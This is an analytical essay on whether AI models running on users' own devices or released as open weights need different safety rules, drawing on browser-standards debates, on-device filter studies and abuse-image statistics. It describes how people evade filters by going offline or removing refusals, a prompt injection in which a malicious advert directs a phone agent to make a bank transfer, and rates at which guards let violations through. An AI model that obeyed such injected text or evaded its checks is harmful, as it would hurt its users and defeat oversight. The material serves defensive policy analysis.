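Mozilla's main objections were about interoperability (whether websites work across browsers) and neutrality between models. Developers adjust their prompts to suit a particular model's quirks. In an example quoted on Hacker News, Archibald wanted home announcements that suited a speaker with a British voice. Gemini first sounded too American, then produced a caricature of British speech, so Archibald had to keep adjusting the prompt. The adjusted prompt might work badly with another company's model, so websites could come to depend on Google's. Maciej Stachowiak, who leads work on Apple's browser engine, raised a similar concern.

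Even the complaint about the policy was partly about interoperability. Archibald expected developers to check which model a visitor's browser used and switch off features to avoid liability. Mozilla therefore only partly supports the case for looser rules. It objects to one company's terms governing a function of the web, without necessarily holding that on-device models should refuse less.

Rick Byers, replying for Google, accepted that there was a risk to interoperability but argued that without such functions, people and businesses might leave the web for closed chatbot apps. He added that if websites came to depend on one model's quirks, Chrome could deliberately change those quirks. His reply addresses Mozilla's main objection but not the one about the policy. The discussion of Bogadi's proposal was mostly about interoperability and doesn't address the policy either. In May 2026, Microsoft's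 Edge team decided to leave the function switched off for now.

Domenic Denicola, a former Google engineer who had worked on the function's design, supported its release but agreed with Mozilla about the policy. Denicola thought the requirement was a poor fit for a web function and that Google probably couldn't enforce it.

Google's instructions, as updated on 19 May 2026, no longer include the requirement that developers acknowledge its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, and Google gives no reason there for the change. The policy could still apply if Chrome's other terms refer to it, because it covers Google's products and services "that refer to this policy".

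### Children and people in crisis

The person using the phone may be a child, or may be thinking about suicide. Nobody else can notice that something is wrong if they can't see the conversation. The ownership argument also depends on the user being a competent adult who chose the tool, but a built-in model reaches everyone who has the phone, including people who would never have looked for an unfiltered one.

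Supporters of looser rules can answer part of this objection. A phone could keep strict settings on a child's account and let adults choose looser ones. Google already adds restrictions for minors. Account settings won't catch every case, since children borrow their parents' phones, but they are more precise than applying a child's restrictions to every adult.

Age settings don't help an adult in crisis, and strict filters can harm them. The app one sec interrupts people when they open social media and asks them to talk through their reasons. Many of its users have ADHD or struggle with their mental health. After the release of iOS 26, the app began using Apple's model to check whether a user seemed to be in deep distress, so that it could show crisis-support information. In *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*, a developer of the app reported that the filters often blocked this check, so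 the app could fail to offer help because the user had written something alarming.

Apple replied that it was investigating, and the thread doesn't mention a fix. The permissive mode wouldn't have solved the problem, because the app requests structured output. The developer asked Apple only to make the errors more specific, not to remove the filters. An error that identified self-harm as the reason for the block would let the app show the support information anyway.

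The objection is much stronger when the model supplies new content. If someone asks for a summary of their own despairing diary entry, the model returns a shorter version of what they wrote, and the app can add a helpline number. But if they ask whether life is worth living, or how to end their life, the model gives them an answer they didn't have before, which can hurt them even if it never leaves the phone. Privacy is therefore not a good reason to relax the rules for such answers.

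### Cases (a) and (d)

The position works well for case (a). The woman owns the phone and the journal, and the text stays on the device. She should get the summary even if her app asks the model to return dates and moods in separate fields, a format Apple's permissive mode doesn't cover. The people she names have interests too, but the summary is private and adds nothing to what she already wrote.

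Her ownership of the journal doesn't mean the model should grant every request she makes about it. If she asked it to work out where the attacker lives now, it would have a reason to refuse, even on the same phone, because the journal may not contain that information.

Case (d) shows that where a model runs justifies little by itself. The person owns the computer, no company sees the request, and the model's developer plays no part in that particular use, but the attack could still shut down someone else's business. The ownership argument doesn't cover this case because it applies only to uses that don't harm other people. The argument about text the user already has doesn't cover it either, because this person wants knowledge and code that aren't in the prompt.

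A supporter could reply that security professionals need similar code to test networks with permission, and that the law already punishes break-ins. Those are reasonable arguments for letting models help with security work, but they apply equally to a model on a rented server. The case for looser rules on a home computer fits smaller requests, such as summarising the security logs from the user's own network.

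## The case that location is the wrong test

If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the dose does the same damage whether the model ran on a phone or in a data centre. Some people who reject the location test for this reason want identical restrictions everywhere. Others want restrictions to depend on the task and the people it could hurt, so that any model would be freer to summarise a user's text than to supply dangerous knowledge.

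### The same restrictions everywhere

Another argument is about trust. People know they are using Siri or Gemini, but few know which computer produced a particular answer, so they will blame Apple or Google if the answer is bad.

Chrome's developers seem to accept that a model on the user's own computer still needs filters. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* says that Chrome can't hide a model's weights from the browser's users, but it still calls for safety filters on the model's output where possible and a way for people to report bad answers.

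The trust argument is weaker for open-weight models. If a stranger has removed a model's refusals, someone who downloads that version has little reason to think the original developer stands behind its answers.

Self-harm is the clearest case for uniform restrictions, because a person at risk is in just as much danger when the model runs on their phone. In its October Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) says its models must not encourage or enable self-harm and should tell people where to find help. The rule also covers indirect signs of risk. If a user writes that they have lost their job, can't pay the rent and want to know where to buy a rope, the model should respond to the possible suicide risk instead of naming a hardware shop.

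Medical advice is a harder case, because the same rule can produce different results on different models. OpenAI wants its models to give medical information without a definitive diagnosis. If someone asks why they get dizzy on standing up, the model should explain that a drop in blood pressure is a typical cause and say when to see a doctor. A large model can probably do that well. A phone-sized one may get the cause wrong, and Apple tells developers not to rely on its small model for facts. A vendor might therefore need tighter medical rules for the small model to keep the risk the same. It would need them because the model is less capable, not because it runs on a phone. A large open-weight model running locally on a workstation might not need them.

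The user's privacy and ownership count for less when the possible victim is someone else. In case (c), where a student makes a fake picture of a classmate, the classmate had no say in which tool the student used and suffers the same humiliation whether the picture came from a laptop or a website. In case (d), the company under attack loses the same business either way. But a phone-sized model that writes poor attack code adds less risk than a leading cloud model, whereas a model's weakness adds risk when it gives medical facts. A vendor aiming for the same level of harm everywhere could be looser with the weak model on attack code and stricter with it on medical facts.

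Uniformity also doesn't settle how strict the rules should be. A company could treat the journal's owner the same way in cases (a) and (b) by summarising the entries both times or by refusing both times. Supporters of uniform rules need another principle to choose between those options.

### Restrictions that depend on the task

OpenAI's rule on transforming supplied text offers an alternative to a location test. OpenAI justifies the rule by saying that reworking text the user already has adds little risk, and that simpler software can do much of this. Refusing would also get in the way of useful work, such as labelling posts for content moderation.

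Under the exception, the model may use only what is in the user's text. It may not fill in missing steps, fix errors in instructions for a harmful act or fetch banned material from a link. The exception covers information but not actions, so calling a forbidden act a "translation" doesn't make it acceptable.

Under this rule, the journal's owner would get her summary in both places, and case (d), a request for new code, would stay restricted in both. Apple's permissive mode and Azure's per-request thresholds let developers build partial versions of this rule.

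The reasoning assumes that only the user will read the result. That assumption fails when someone wants to translate an extremist recruitment pamphlet. A researcher or moderator may need the translation to understand it, but a recruiter may want to share it with people who couldn't read the original. The exception includes translation and seems to cover extremist material, which OpenAI classes as sensitive rather than prohibited. But OpenAI also bars its models from creating content that aids violent extremist agendas. A sensible reading is that the model should translate the pamphlet unless the user reveals a plan to recruit with it, which a recruiter can easily hide.

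Threats raise a different problem, because a change of wording can make them worse. Correcting a letter's grammar is an ordinary transformation, and OpenAI's exception mentions grammar, but if the letter threatens a neighbour, a polished version may frighten the neighbour more. OpenAI separately tells its models not to improve users' plans for illegal acts, so the model should decline to sharpen the letter. But it should help someone who wants to remove the threats from an angry message before sending it, or someone who received the letter and wants a summary for the police. All three people could paste in the same text, and a filter that checked only that text would treat them alike. To apply a task-based rule well, the software has to consider whom the new version would affect and how.

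A request about a stolen file may give no clue that the file was stolen. OpenAI tells its models to assume that users have the right to share what they upload. In one of its examples, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, and the model should produce it. A thief could make the same request about a stolen customer list. The thief already has the data, but a model can make it much easier to use. For example, a summary of thousands of leaked emails could show a blackmailer which one to use. The argument that the user already has the material is therefore weaker when a file is long and full of other people's details.

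Refusing every such request would block the alumni secretary and journalists who work on leaks. OpenAI says the model often lacks the context to judge, so it relies instead on measures outside the model, such as blocking particular requests, watching for unusual activity and responding to reports.

### Requests that move between devices and servers

One practical problem with a location rule is that users may not know where their requests go. In Apple's crafts demonstration, a conversation started on the phone and continued on Private Cloud Compute. Something similar could happen on websites that use the Prompt API. Grant (2025) wrote that Chrome and Edge ran the API only on the device, but that its design would also let a browser rely entirely on cloud services.

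Developers can already swap a local model for a cloud model. The minutes of W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* for 28 May 2026 describe an experimental browser extension from the Chrome team that can answer the same requests with a local model or with cloud services from Google or OpenAI. The team has also published a polyfill, which is code that supplies a function the browser lacks. Chrome for Developers' *An experimental polyfill for the Prompt API* warns that an app using the polyfill with a cloud model can no longer guarantee that sensitive data stays on the device.

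Suppose a browser runs short prompts on the laptop's own model and sends long ones to a server, where its maker has set stricter filters. A woman gets a summary of one violent journal entry, but the next day her request for a summary of the whole month is refused. She may conclude that something in the other entries was unacceptable, when only the length of the text had changed. She might also discover that turning off the Wi-Fi brings the looser filters back. Anyone trying to avoid the strict filters could do the same.

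A vendor could reduce this problem by having the browser show the user where it sent each request, or by applying one set of rules to any request that might go to either place. The problem doesn't arise for someone who runs an open-weight model offline, because the request has only one place to go. It mainly affects built-in models that route requests automatically.

### The W3C's debate about hiding the location

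The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) develops web standards, and its Technical Architecture Group reviews new proposals. In May 2025 Google's Chrome team asked the group to review the Prompt API. The review dealt mainly with privacy, security and whether sites would work across browsers, not with safety filters. But the group had to consider whether a website should be able to find out where the model runs.

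Members took different views in meetings, speaking for themselves rather than for the group. According to the group's public log, Marcos Cáceres argued in July 2025 that it didn't matter whether the model ran on the device, and pointed out that Apple's platform didn't guarantee that it would. Another member, whom the minutes call Jeffrey, suggested requiring browsers to act "as if" the model ran on the device, but letting them use the cloud if they could offer the same privacy. In an earlier meeting, a member called Christian had preferred to trust a local model.

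The group published its first review on 26 August 2025 and withdrew it the next day. In it, the group had questioned whether local models would stay local, given the trend towards systems that send complicated prompts to servers. Domenic Denicola, who had submitted the proposal, called the review inaccurate. Two of its quotations, including one about revealing where the model runs, did not appear in Google's document, and Denicola suspected that an AI tool had invented them. The group accepted "full responsibility", apologised for not reviewing the proposal accurately and thoroughly, and reopened it. It did not explain in its apology how the errors had arisen.

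Denicola also corrected the review on the substance. Google's team had designed the function so that a site's code would work the same way wherever the model ran. The team considered telling sites where the model was running but tentatively decided against it. It was less sure about a related set of writing tools. A copy of that project's description on Ecosyste.ms lists letting developers know or control where the model runs as a possible goal, since a site could then guarantee that users' data stays on the device.

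During the new review, Liebel (2025) asked whether the function was for on-device models, external servers or both, and Grant answered that the design allowed either. Cáceres (2025) posted the second review on 10 November and reported that members had not reached consensus. Some of the group's concerns conflicted. Location can affect privacy and the quality of answers, so sites "may need to be able to respond to those differences". But the group also wanted Google to consider whether hiding the location would make it harder to fingerprint visitors, meaning to recognise them from details of their device and software.

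A location-based safety rule would undermine any attempt to hide where a model runs. If on-device models answered a borderline question that server models refused, a website could ask a visitor's model that question and work out where it was running.

Hiding where a model runs is easier for some functions than for others. Denicola (2025) argued that websites don't need to know which model is behind a function with one task, such as translation, but that hiding this is much trickier for open-ended prompting. Similarly, a vendor can write one set of safety rules for a summariser and apply it on any machine, but this is likely to be harder for open-ended prompting, where users can ask for anything.

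Google released the Prompt API in Chrome 148 in spring 2026. Bogadi listed the status of the W3C review as "Issues addressed", although Rick Byers, a colleague at Google, noted that the group had not agreed. At the meeting in May, Benjamin VanderSloot warned that the shape of the API is in question if models aren't interchangeable. Mike Wasserman of the Chrome team then described interchangeable models as a design goal. Models could fail to be interchangeable if they refuse different requests. Wasserman hoped to test models on a shared set of tasks, which could include borderline requests.

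Other proposals would give people more control over location. The speech recognition feature in W3C TAG's *On-device Web Speech API* (2025) would let a website insist on processing speech on the device. At a meeting on 2 April 2026, which W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) records, Ehsan Toreini of Samsung presented a plan for users to limit where a browser runs a model. It has five settings:

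- **Personal-secure** means a secure area of the user's own device.
- **Personal** means anywhere on that device.
- **Remote-secure** means a secure area of a remote machine.
- **Remote-attested** means a remote machine with legal or contractual guarantees.
- **Remote** means a remote machine with no guarantees.

The browser would choose the most private setting that both the user and the website's developer accepted. Private Cloud Compute would probably count as remote-secure, while a cloud provider's promise not to read prompts would be remote-attested. Denicola had raised the same distinction by asking whether private cloud systems protect data through technology or mostly through contracts.

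Anssi Kostiainen, who chaired the meeting, objected that nobody could test the feature, so the standard couldn't require it. Kostiainen compared the feature with Do Not Track, a browser setting that lost support because it was hard to make websites comply. Mark Foltz suggested that an audit log might show users which hardware handled their requests. Outsiders would have similar trouble checking whether a vendor followed a location-based safety rule, except in systems built for outside verification, such as Private Cloud Compute.

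### What location still decides

Location affects who can see a request, keep a record of it and stop the next one, even if it doesn't affect how bad an output is. An ordinary cloud provider can do all three, while the developer of an open-weight model running offline can do none.

OpenAI's rules for its models depend partly on OpenAI being able to act after a model has answered. OpenAI accepts that a question about common shoplifting methods, apparently from a shopkeeper, could come from a shoplifter, and it tells the model to answer anyway, without detailed instructions. Any abuse breaches its usage policies, and it may act against the user's account. If a phone maker copied this rule into an on-device model, a shopkeeper would get the same useful answer, but the phone maker would probably never learn about a shoplifter who abused it.

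That doesn't justify looser or stricter rules for everything on a device, because monitoring matters much more for some tasks than others. The journal's owner loses little if no company can review her summary, and she gains privacy. The people on a stolen customer list lose a chance that somebody will notice the theft. A vendor could make the on-device model more cautious about requests like the thief's, but that would also inconvenience the alumni secretary, and the thief could still extract the phone numbers with a spreadsheet program. The extra caution makes more sense when the model supplies a skill the user lacks, as in case (d).

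For someone in crisis, the trade-off is less clear. A cloud provider could notice that a person had asked about suicide every night for a week. An on-device app can show a helpline number straight away, but nobody at the company will see the pattern. However, some people may write honestly about suicide only if they are sure nobody else can read it.

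## The case for stricter rules on models the vendor cannot recall

Suppose a company discovers, after releasing a model, that certain prompts get it to write working ransomware. If the model runs only on the company's servers, the company can search its logs for people who have used them, ban their accounts, patch the filter and, if that fails, withdraw the model. If the weights are public, it can do none of this for copies people have already downloaded. It can publish a safer version, but anyone who wants ransomware will keep the old one.

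Developers never find every flaw before release. A cloud provider can fix the flaws it missed, but the developer of a downloadable model can't fix copies people have already downloaded, and should therefore leave a wider margin of safety. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes a similar warning from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute thinks the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

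An open-weight model that turns out to be too strict is also easier to correct than one that is too loose. The developer can release a looser version and users will gladly switch, but the people who benefit from a model that is too loose have no reason to switch to a stricter one.

This argument applies to open weights wherever they run, including on a rented server. It applies much less to the model that comes with a phone, because the vendor can patch or replace it in a system update. Vendors can also update some business products. Help Net Security's *Microsoft expands Sovereign Cloud security with governance, local productivity and AI* describes Microsoft's support for updates to Foundry Local, which runs large models on customers' own hardware without an outside connection. Presumably, though, an update reaches a disconnected machine only when the customer installs it.

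A vendor that can patch its on-device model could even start with looser settings on minor matters and tighten them if they cause trouble. But without logs, the vendor has to wait for users or researchers to report a flaw, and someone exploiting the flaw won't report it. Private cloud inference has the same problem, but the provider can patch all its servers at once.

### Which controls need a server

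Ansari's list of 20 controls shows how much a provider gives up when a model leaves its servers. Seven of the controls intervene in what a model does, and four of those work through the user's connection to the provider: customer licensing, limits on which countries can use the model, rate limits, and an off-switch that suspends a customer or retires a model. Someone running a model offline has no such connection. The other three are output filters, limits on an agent's actions, and sandboxes that isolate an agent's tools from the rest of the computer. These can run on any machine, but the owner of a home computer can switch them off.

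Models that run locally are also hard to monitor from outside. A program on a laptop can count requests as easily as a server can, but nobody else receives the count. Ansari concludes that a model on a consumer machine with no network supervisor has no shared monitoring, and that governments would have to control the chips instead.

Ansari also asks which safeguards survive if someone alters the weights. Safeguards inside the model may not survive. Safeguards in the surrounding software do, unless the same person controls that software, and the same is true of safeguards on the provider's platform. On a home computer with an open-weight model, one person controls the weights, the software and the platform. The owner of an ordinary phone usually controls none of these for the built-in model, which is another reason to treat the two cases differently.

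Cloud controls have serious limits, though. Ansari rated 13 of the 20 controls adequate against an unsophisticated user of a cloud service, but only 6 against a moderately capable user, 3 against a state-level user, and none against a state that runs its own servers. These are mostly one researcher's judgements. A second rater checked the readiness ratings of seven controls and agreed exactly on five, but no second rater checked the ratings of adequacy against particular attackers.

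### How well filters on devices work

A vendor that can't monitor its model can still ship a filter with it. Small models may need a filter more than large ones do, because developers quantize them to fit on phones. Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, which makes them less precise.

Compressing a model can weaken its safety training as well as its accuracy. *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) tested seven compressed models on a phone with harmful requests in plain language, without any jailbreak. Three of the models gave usable answers more than 80% of the time. The team didn't test the uncompressed versions, so the experiment can't show how much of this was due to compression. Some small models may never have had much safety training.

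LiteLMGuard is a filter with 15 million parameters, about one two-hundredth the size of Apple's standard on-device model. It reads each prompt and decides whether the main model should answer. Because it is separate from the main model, it still works if someone has tampered with that model before the user downloads it. Across two sets of harmful requests, some disguised with jailbreaks, it cut unsafe answers by at least 87% on average. It sorted 94% of the prompts correctly, which put it second among six filters. The other five run on servers, and most are more than 100 times larger. It added an average delay of about 135 milliseconds on three phones, which few people would notice.

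The 94% figure comes from tests on harmful prompts only, so it doesn't measure how often LiteLMGuard would block harmless text, such as a camping question or a diary. The filter classified 97.75% of the team's own mixed test data correctly, but that data resembled its training data. The filter also checks only prompts, so it can't catch a harmful answer to an innocent question.

*SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) adds checks around a 4-billion-parameter model. The system screens and classifies each request, looks up supporting documents if necessary, and checks the answer before releasing it. In a test on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, the model alone refused 69% of the harmful prompts, and the full system stopped 88%.

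But the share of harmless prompts it blocked rose from 1.5% to 10.5%. Someone using the model to summarise a journal could see about one request in ten fail, instead of one in seventy. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a rival system, allowed every harmless prompt but stopped only 52% of the harmful ones.

SAFESHIELD did worse on a more varied set of 600 cases, handling 83% correctly overall and 70% of those that depended on whether an answer was acceptable. Many of these required value judgements, such as how to respond to a comparison between ethnic groups.

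In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues let the system record its decision to reject a request but continue anyway. The share of harmful requests it stopped fell from 81.5% to 54%. A record helps only if something acts on it, and on a private device the only person who can do so may be the one who made the request. A company running its own model can make better use of the records because its security staff can review them without sending anything to the vendor.

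Agents that operate a phone need a different kind of guard, because the harm comes from what they do. A malicious advert on the screen might contain an instruction to send a bank transfer to someone else. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) trained a model of about 2 billion parameters to check each action before the agent takes it. To save memory, the guard processes the current screen and at most three earlier steps, and keeps a short running note of what the user authorised and what the agent has done.

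The part of the note about authorisation matters a lot to the guard's accuracy. The team tested the guard on 35 pairs of identical actions, where the user had authorised one action in each pair but not the other. It handled 22 pairs correctly with the full note and 7 without the authorisation part.

The table compares guards on 210 simulated sessions that contain violations and 210 matching harmless ones.

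| Guard | Where it ran | Violations recognised and blocked | Violations let through | Harmless tasks interrupted | Median delay per action | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Cloud | 95.5% | 3.4% | 7.6% | 5.1 seconds | Not applicable |
| Kimi K2.6 | Cloud | 87.2% | 10.0% | 8.1% | 25.4 seconds | Not applicable |
| MobileGrail, full precision with extra training | Not on a phone | 76.2% | 20.3% | 15.7% | Not measured on a phone | Not measured on a phone |
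| MobileGrail, compressed to 4 bits | Phone | 71.4% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 4.7 seconds | 3.67 GiB |

(The two violation columns don't add up to 100% because the guards sometimes blocked an action without recognising it as a violation.)

The phone version let through more than five times as many violations as Gemini and interrupted almost twice as many harmless tasks. Some of that gap may come from the instructions, since the cloud models received detailed rules for particular apps and MobileGrail received only general ones. The phone guard was slightly faster than Gemini, but at 4.7 seconds per action it still adds 47 seconds to a ten-step task. Its main advantage is privacy, because a cloud guard has to be sent every screen, including messages and medical records.

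A weaker guard is still much better than none. When Zhang and colleagues used the full-precision version to protect a larger agent, fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3 across 110 tasks. The agent also completed 58 tasks instead of 48, because the guard gave a reason whenever it blocked an action, which let the agent return to the user's request. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, because some attacks that would have fully succeeded were stopped partway.

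MobileGrail mostly protects the phone's owner from other people, so the owner has good reason to leave it on. But an owner who wants attack code has no reason to leave on a filter that blocks it. The test results therefore support using filters against accidents, hijacked agents and casual misuse, but they don't show that a filter makes a dangerous model safe to publish.

### Checking a machine before unlocking the model

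Vendors have an option between keeping a model on their own servers and giving the weights away. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) describes how a vendor can put a model on a customer's machine and still control when it runs.

The vendor holds back the model, or the key that decrypts it, until the customer's machine passes a check called attestation. The machine's hardware reports what software is running, and a verifier compares the report with an approved configuration. If they match, the machine gets access. A separate check covers where the model's files came from, because an approved machine could still load a tampered model. Private Cloud Compute uses attestation in the other direction, with the user's phone checking the company's server.

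The machine has to keep supplying fresh evidence, and its access expires if the evidence stops matching. Microsoft designed this mainly to prevent theft and tampering, but it could also restore something close to a recall. If the vendor found a dangerous flaw in one version, it could remove that version from the approved list and let access expire.

A lease that a machine must renew by checking in with the vendor would work less well offline. Microsoft warns that disconnected machines can't rely on live policy updates or on the vendor revoking access, so they have to enforce the rules locally. The vendor would have to choose how long the lease lasts. A one-day lease would allow a fast recall but could leave someone on a long trip without a model, while a one-month lease could leave a flawed model running for a month.

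Attestation also can't identify harmful requests, because it only confirms that the approved software is running. Microsoft recommends using a separate program with fixed rules to decide which actions the model may take, and requiring independent approval for actions that are hard to undo.

The technology isn't ready for general use either. Ansari estimated that secure-hardware attestation was two to three years away even for cloud models, because the hardware exists but the main providers don't yet offer it through their ordinary model services. It doesn't help with open weights, because people who already have a readable copy don't need a key. It also hides some of what is on a computer from its owner, which anyone persuaded by the ownership argument will dislike. I think that is a reasonable trade-off for a hospital or a factory that wants a powerful model on site, but hard to justify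 for a diary summariser.

### Removing dangerous abilities before release

If a developer can't recall a model or rely on its filters, it can try to keep the model from learning the dangerous skill. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking material from the training data and practice tasks but kept general coding. When Moonshot tested whether the model could find and exploit software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the test tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version without the cuts.

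This is a modest reduction. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still solved four tasks in five. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, solved only 33.3%. The reduction may be small partly because exploiting a program takes many of the same skills as writing or repairing one. The cuts may also have come too late in training to affect what the base model already knew. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the new model as built on the same base as K3, with most of the difference in later training.

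Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", not to make the model harmless. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so the cuts took K3.1 Pro from above an available rival to below it. This matters more for marginal risk than a 9.5-point drop might suggest.

This standard is flawed because it depends on the least cautious competitor. If DeepSeek released a model that scored 95%, Moonshot could release one that scored 94% and still meet its aim. The cuts also hurt defenders. Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software, especially in old systems that get little attention. A model that is worse at exploiting flaws is probably also worse at confirming them.

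Filtering has worked better in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch without text relevant to biological weapons. The models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge but did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. They also resisted relearning the knowledge when the team trained them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. Biology may suit this approach because a model can do most ordinary work without knowing much about dangerous viruses, whereas a coding model needs to understand how programs fail.

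The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. This is a serious gap if the model can search the web. For a summariser, though, the result is close to OpenAI's distinction between reworking and supplying material. The model can work with what the user already has but can't add much of its own, even if nobody is enforcing a rule.

A developer also needs to know how dangerous the model would be without its refusals, since some users will remove them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have let people do slightly more in biology than other open models did.

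This is a much better test than asking an unaltered model harmful questions and counting its refusals. But it shows only what one skilled team could get out of the model with the methods of 2025, and OpenAI can't recall gpt-oss if someone later finds a better method.

Developers can leave time for outside testing by running a new model on their own servers before publishing the weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the weights for 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart, dates from that period. During those 11 days, Moonshot could still have withheld the weights. It planned a similar gap for K3.1 Pro, which it announced in late October with the weights to follow by 4 November. Less than two weeks is a short time to find flaws that might take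 months to appear, but the delay is a very small burden on the developer.

### When freer models are available to download

Strict rules on a small built-in model may seem pointless when anyone can download a less restricted one, as the developer of the journal app considered doing. On this view, the rules mainly inconvenience people who don't know how to do that or don't want to.

This objection is mostly right about deliberate misuse. The person in case (d), who wants to break into a company's network, has little reason to use a phone's summariser when much stronger models are available. Making the summariser stricter won't stop people like this, however many there are.

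The objection is weaker when the filter protects the user. A teenager in crisis will probably use whatever model came with the phone, and a hijacked agent can empty its owner's bank account even if the owner could have installed a different model. The built-in safeguards matter in both cases because the user hasn't tried to bypass them.

The argument that restrictions do little because people can download a freer model also fails for the most capable open models. Until someone releases the first open model that can do a given harmful thing, there is no freer model with that ability to download. The developer who releases first adds the most risk and can't undo it, while one who later releases a weaker model adds little, even though that model can't be recalled either.

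The strictness of the rules should therefore depend on what a release adds as well as on whether the vendor can reverse it. Apple's summariser adds almost nothing to what a journal's owner already has, and Apple can update it, so the argument for stricter rules on models the vendor cannot recall gives Apple no reason to refuse the woman in case (a). The argument bears on case (d) because it gives the developer of a leading open-weight model a strong reason to test for hacking ability and reduce it before release.

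Case (c), the student with a photo of a classmate, is harder. The developer can't recall the image generator, and the classmate could suffer real harm. Leaving sexual images out of the training data could make sexual fakes harder to produce. But other humiliating fakes require the same ability to draw a recognisable person as a birthday cartoon, so the developer couldn't remove that ability without also preventing harmless uses.

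## How much misuse comes from models run locally

Nobody knows what share of AI misuse comes from models on people's own computers. The evidence is best for child sexual abuse images, because offenders on some forums explain why they prefer local models. But the largest wave of sexualised images described below came from Grok, a cloud chatbot. With fraud and cyberattacks, investigators often see the damage without learning where the model ran.

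### What would count as evidence

The marginal risk of local models depends on what people would have used instead, so a count of crimes committed with local models isn't enough to measure it. If a scammer writes an email with a model on a laptop but would otherwise have used a free chatbot, running the model locally has added no harm. The alternatives include cloud models, with whatever filters and monitoring they have, as well as older software and doing the work by hand.

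Good evidence would show what offenders do when they can't use a local model. Police might find that a cloud service refused someone's requests before a model on their home computer fulfilled them. Researchers could check whether a crime became more common after the release of an open-weight model that made it easier, while similar crimes did not. Offenders' explanations are weaker evidence, since offenders may be boasting or guessing.

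The available records also capture more of the misuse of cloud models than of local ones. Cloud providers log misuse and sometimes publish cases, but a request to an offline model enters the statistics only if someone finds the output or the police seize the machine. Counting known cases therefore makes cloud models look worse than they are relative to local ones, especially models from the companies that search hardest for abuse.

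### Child sexual abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation, finds child sexual abuse images online and works to remove them. In 2025 its analysts judged that 8,029 AI-made images and videos realistically depicted child sexual abuse, according to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024.

Still images and videos followed different trends. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025 together. Subtracting the 2025 count leaves about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them still images, so the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025 while the number of videos rose sharply. Several open-source video models came out that year, and the IWF's analysts think some offenders switched to video.

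The IWF counted 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). However, 2025 was a low year for still images, and the IWF warns that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports.

These counts don't show how many of the images came from local models. But the IWF says offenders' "tool of choice" is still open-source models, which they can run offline. Users of some dark web forums warn each other against cloud models such as Grok Imagine because they worry that a cloud company could keep their data and trace them. Some forums ban people who try to make these images with cloud models.

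Offenders also share small add-ons that adapt an image model to produce abuse images, including images of particular children. IWF analysts found 202 custom models on one forum in December 2025. People can make these add-ons on an ordinary laptop and use them without an internet connection, so no company can switch them off.

This is the best evidence that running models locally adds harm. The offenders avoid available cloud tools because of the monitoring, which suggests that some would produce less, or take more risks, if they had only cloud models. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) similarly argue in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that local models lower the effort needed to offend because they offer anonymity and are easy to customise. But forums devoted to anonymity attract cautious people, so offenders who carelessly use cloud chatbots are less likely to be on them.

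American figures come from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports from companies and the public and passes them to the police. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports linked to AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

Most of that last increase has little to do with AI-made images. Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and NCMEC could act on none of them. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that the first 380,000 came from Amazon scanning the data it used to train its models for matches with known abuse images. Amazon had set the scan to flag even doubtful matches. None of those reports concerned an AI-made image, but the reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI", so for months journalists and politicians thought the figure showed a surge in AI-made abuse images.

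NCMEC has since sorted the other reports from 2025. More than 145,000 were about people who used AI to engage with or alter an existing abuse file without a text prompt. More than 30,000 were about people who tried to generate new material by uploading a file and typing a prompt, and more than 7,000 were about people who had generated or possessed such material. Another 133,000 didn't contain enough information to classify.

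The 30,000 reported attempts probably come almost entirely from cloud services, because somebody had to see the upload and the prompt to report an attempt. An attempt on a home computer produces no report. The figure shows that many people try to misuse cloud models, despite the warnings on dark web forums. It doesn't measure how many succeeded, and some of the reports may exist because a filter caught the attempt.

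### Intimate images made without consent

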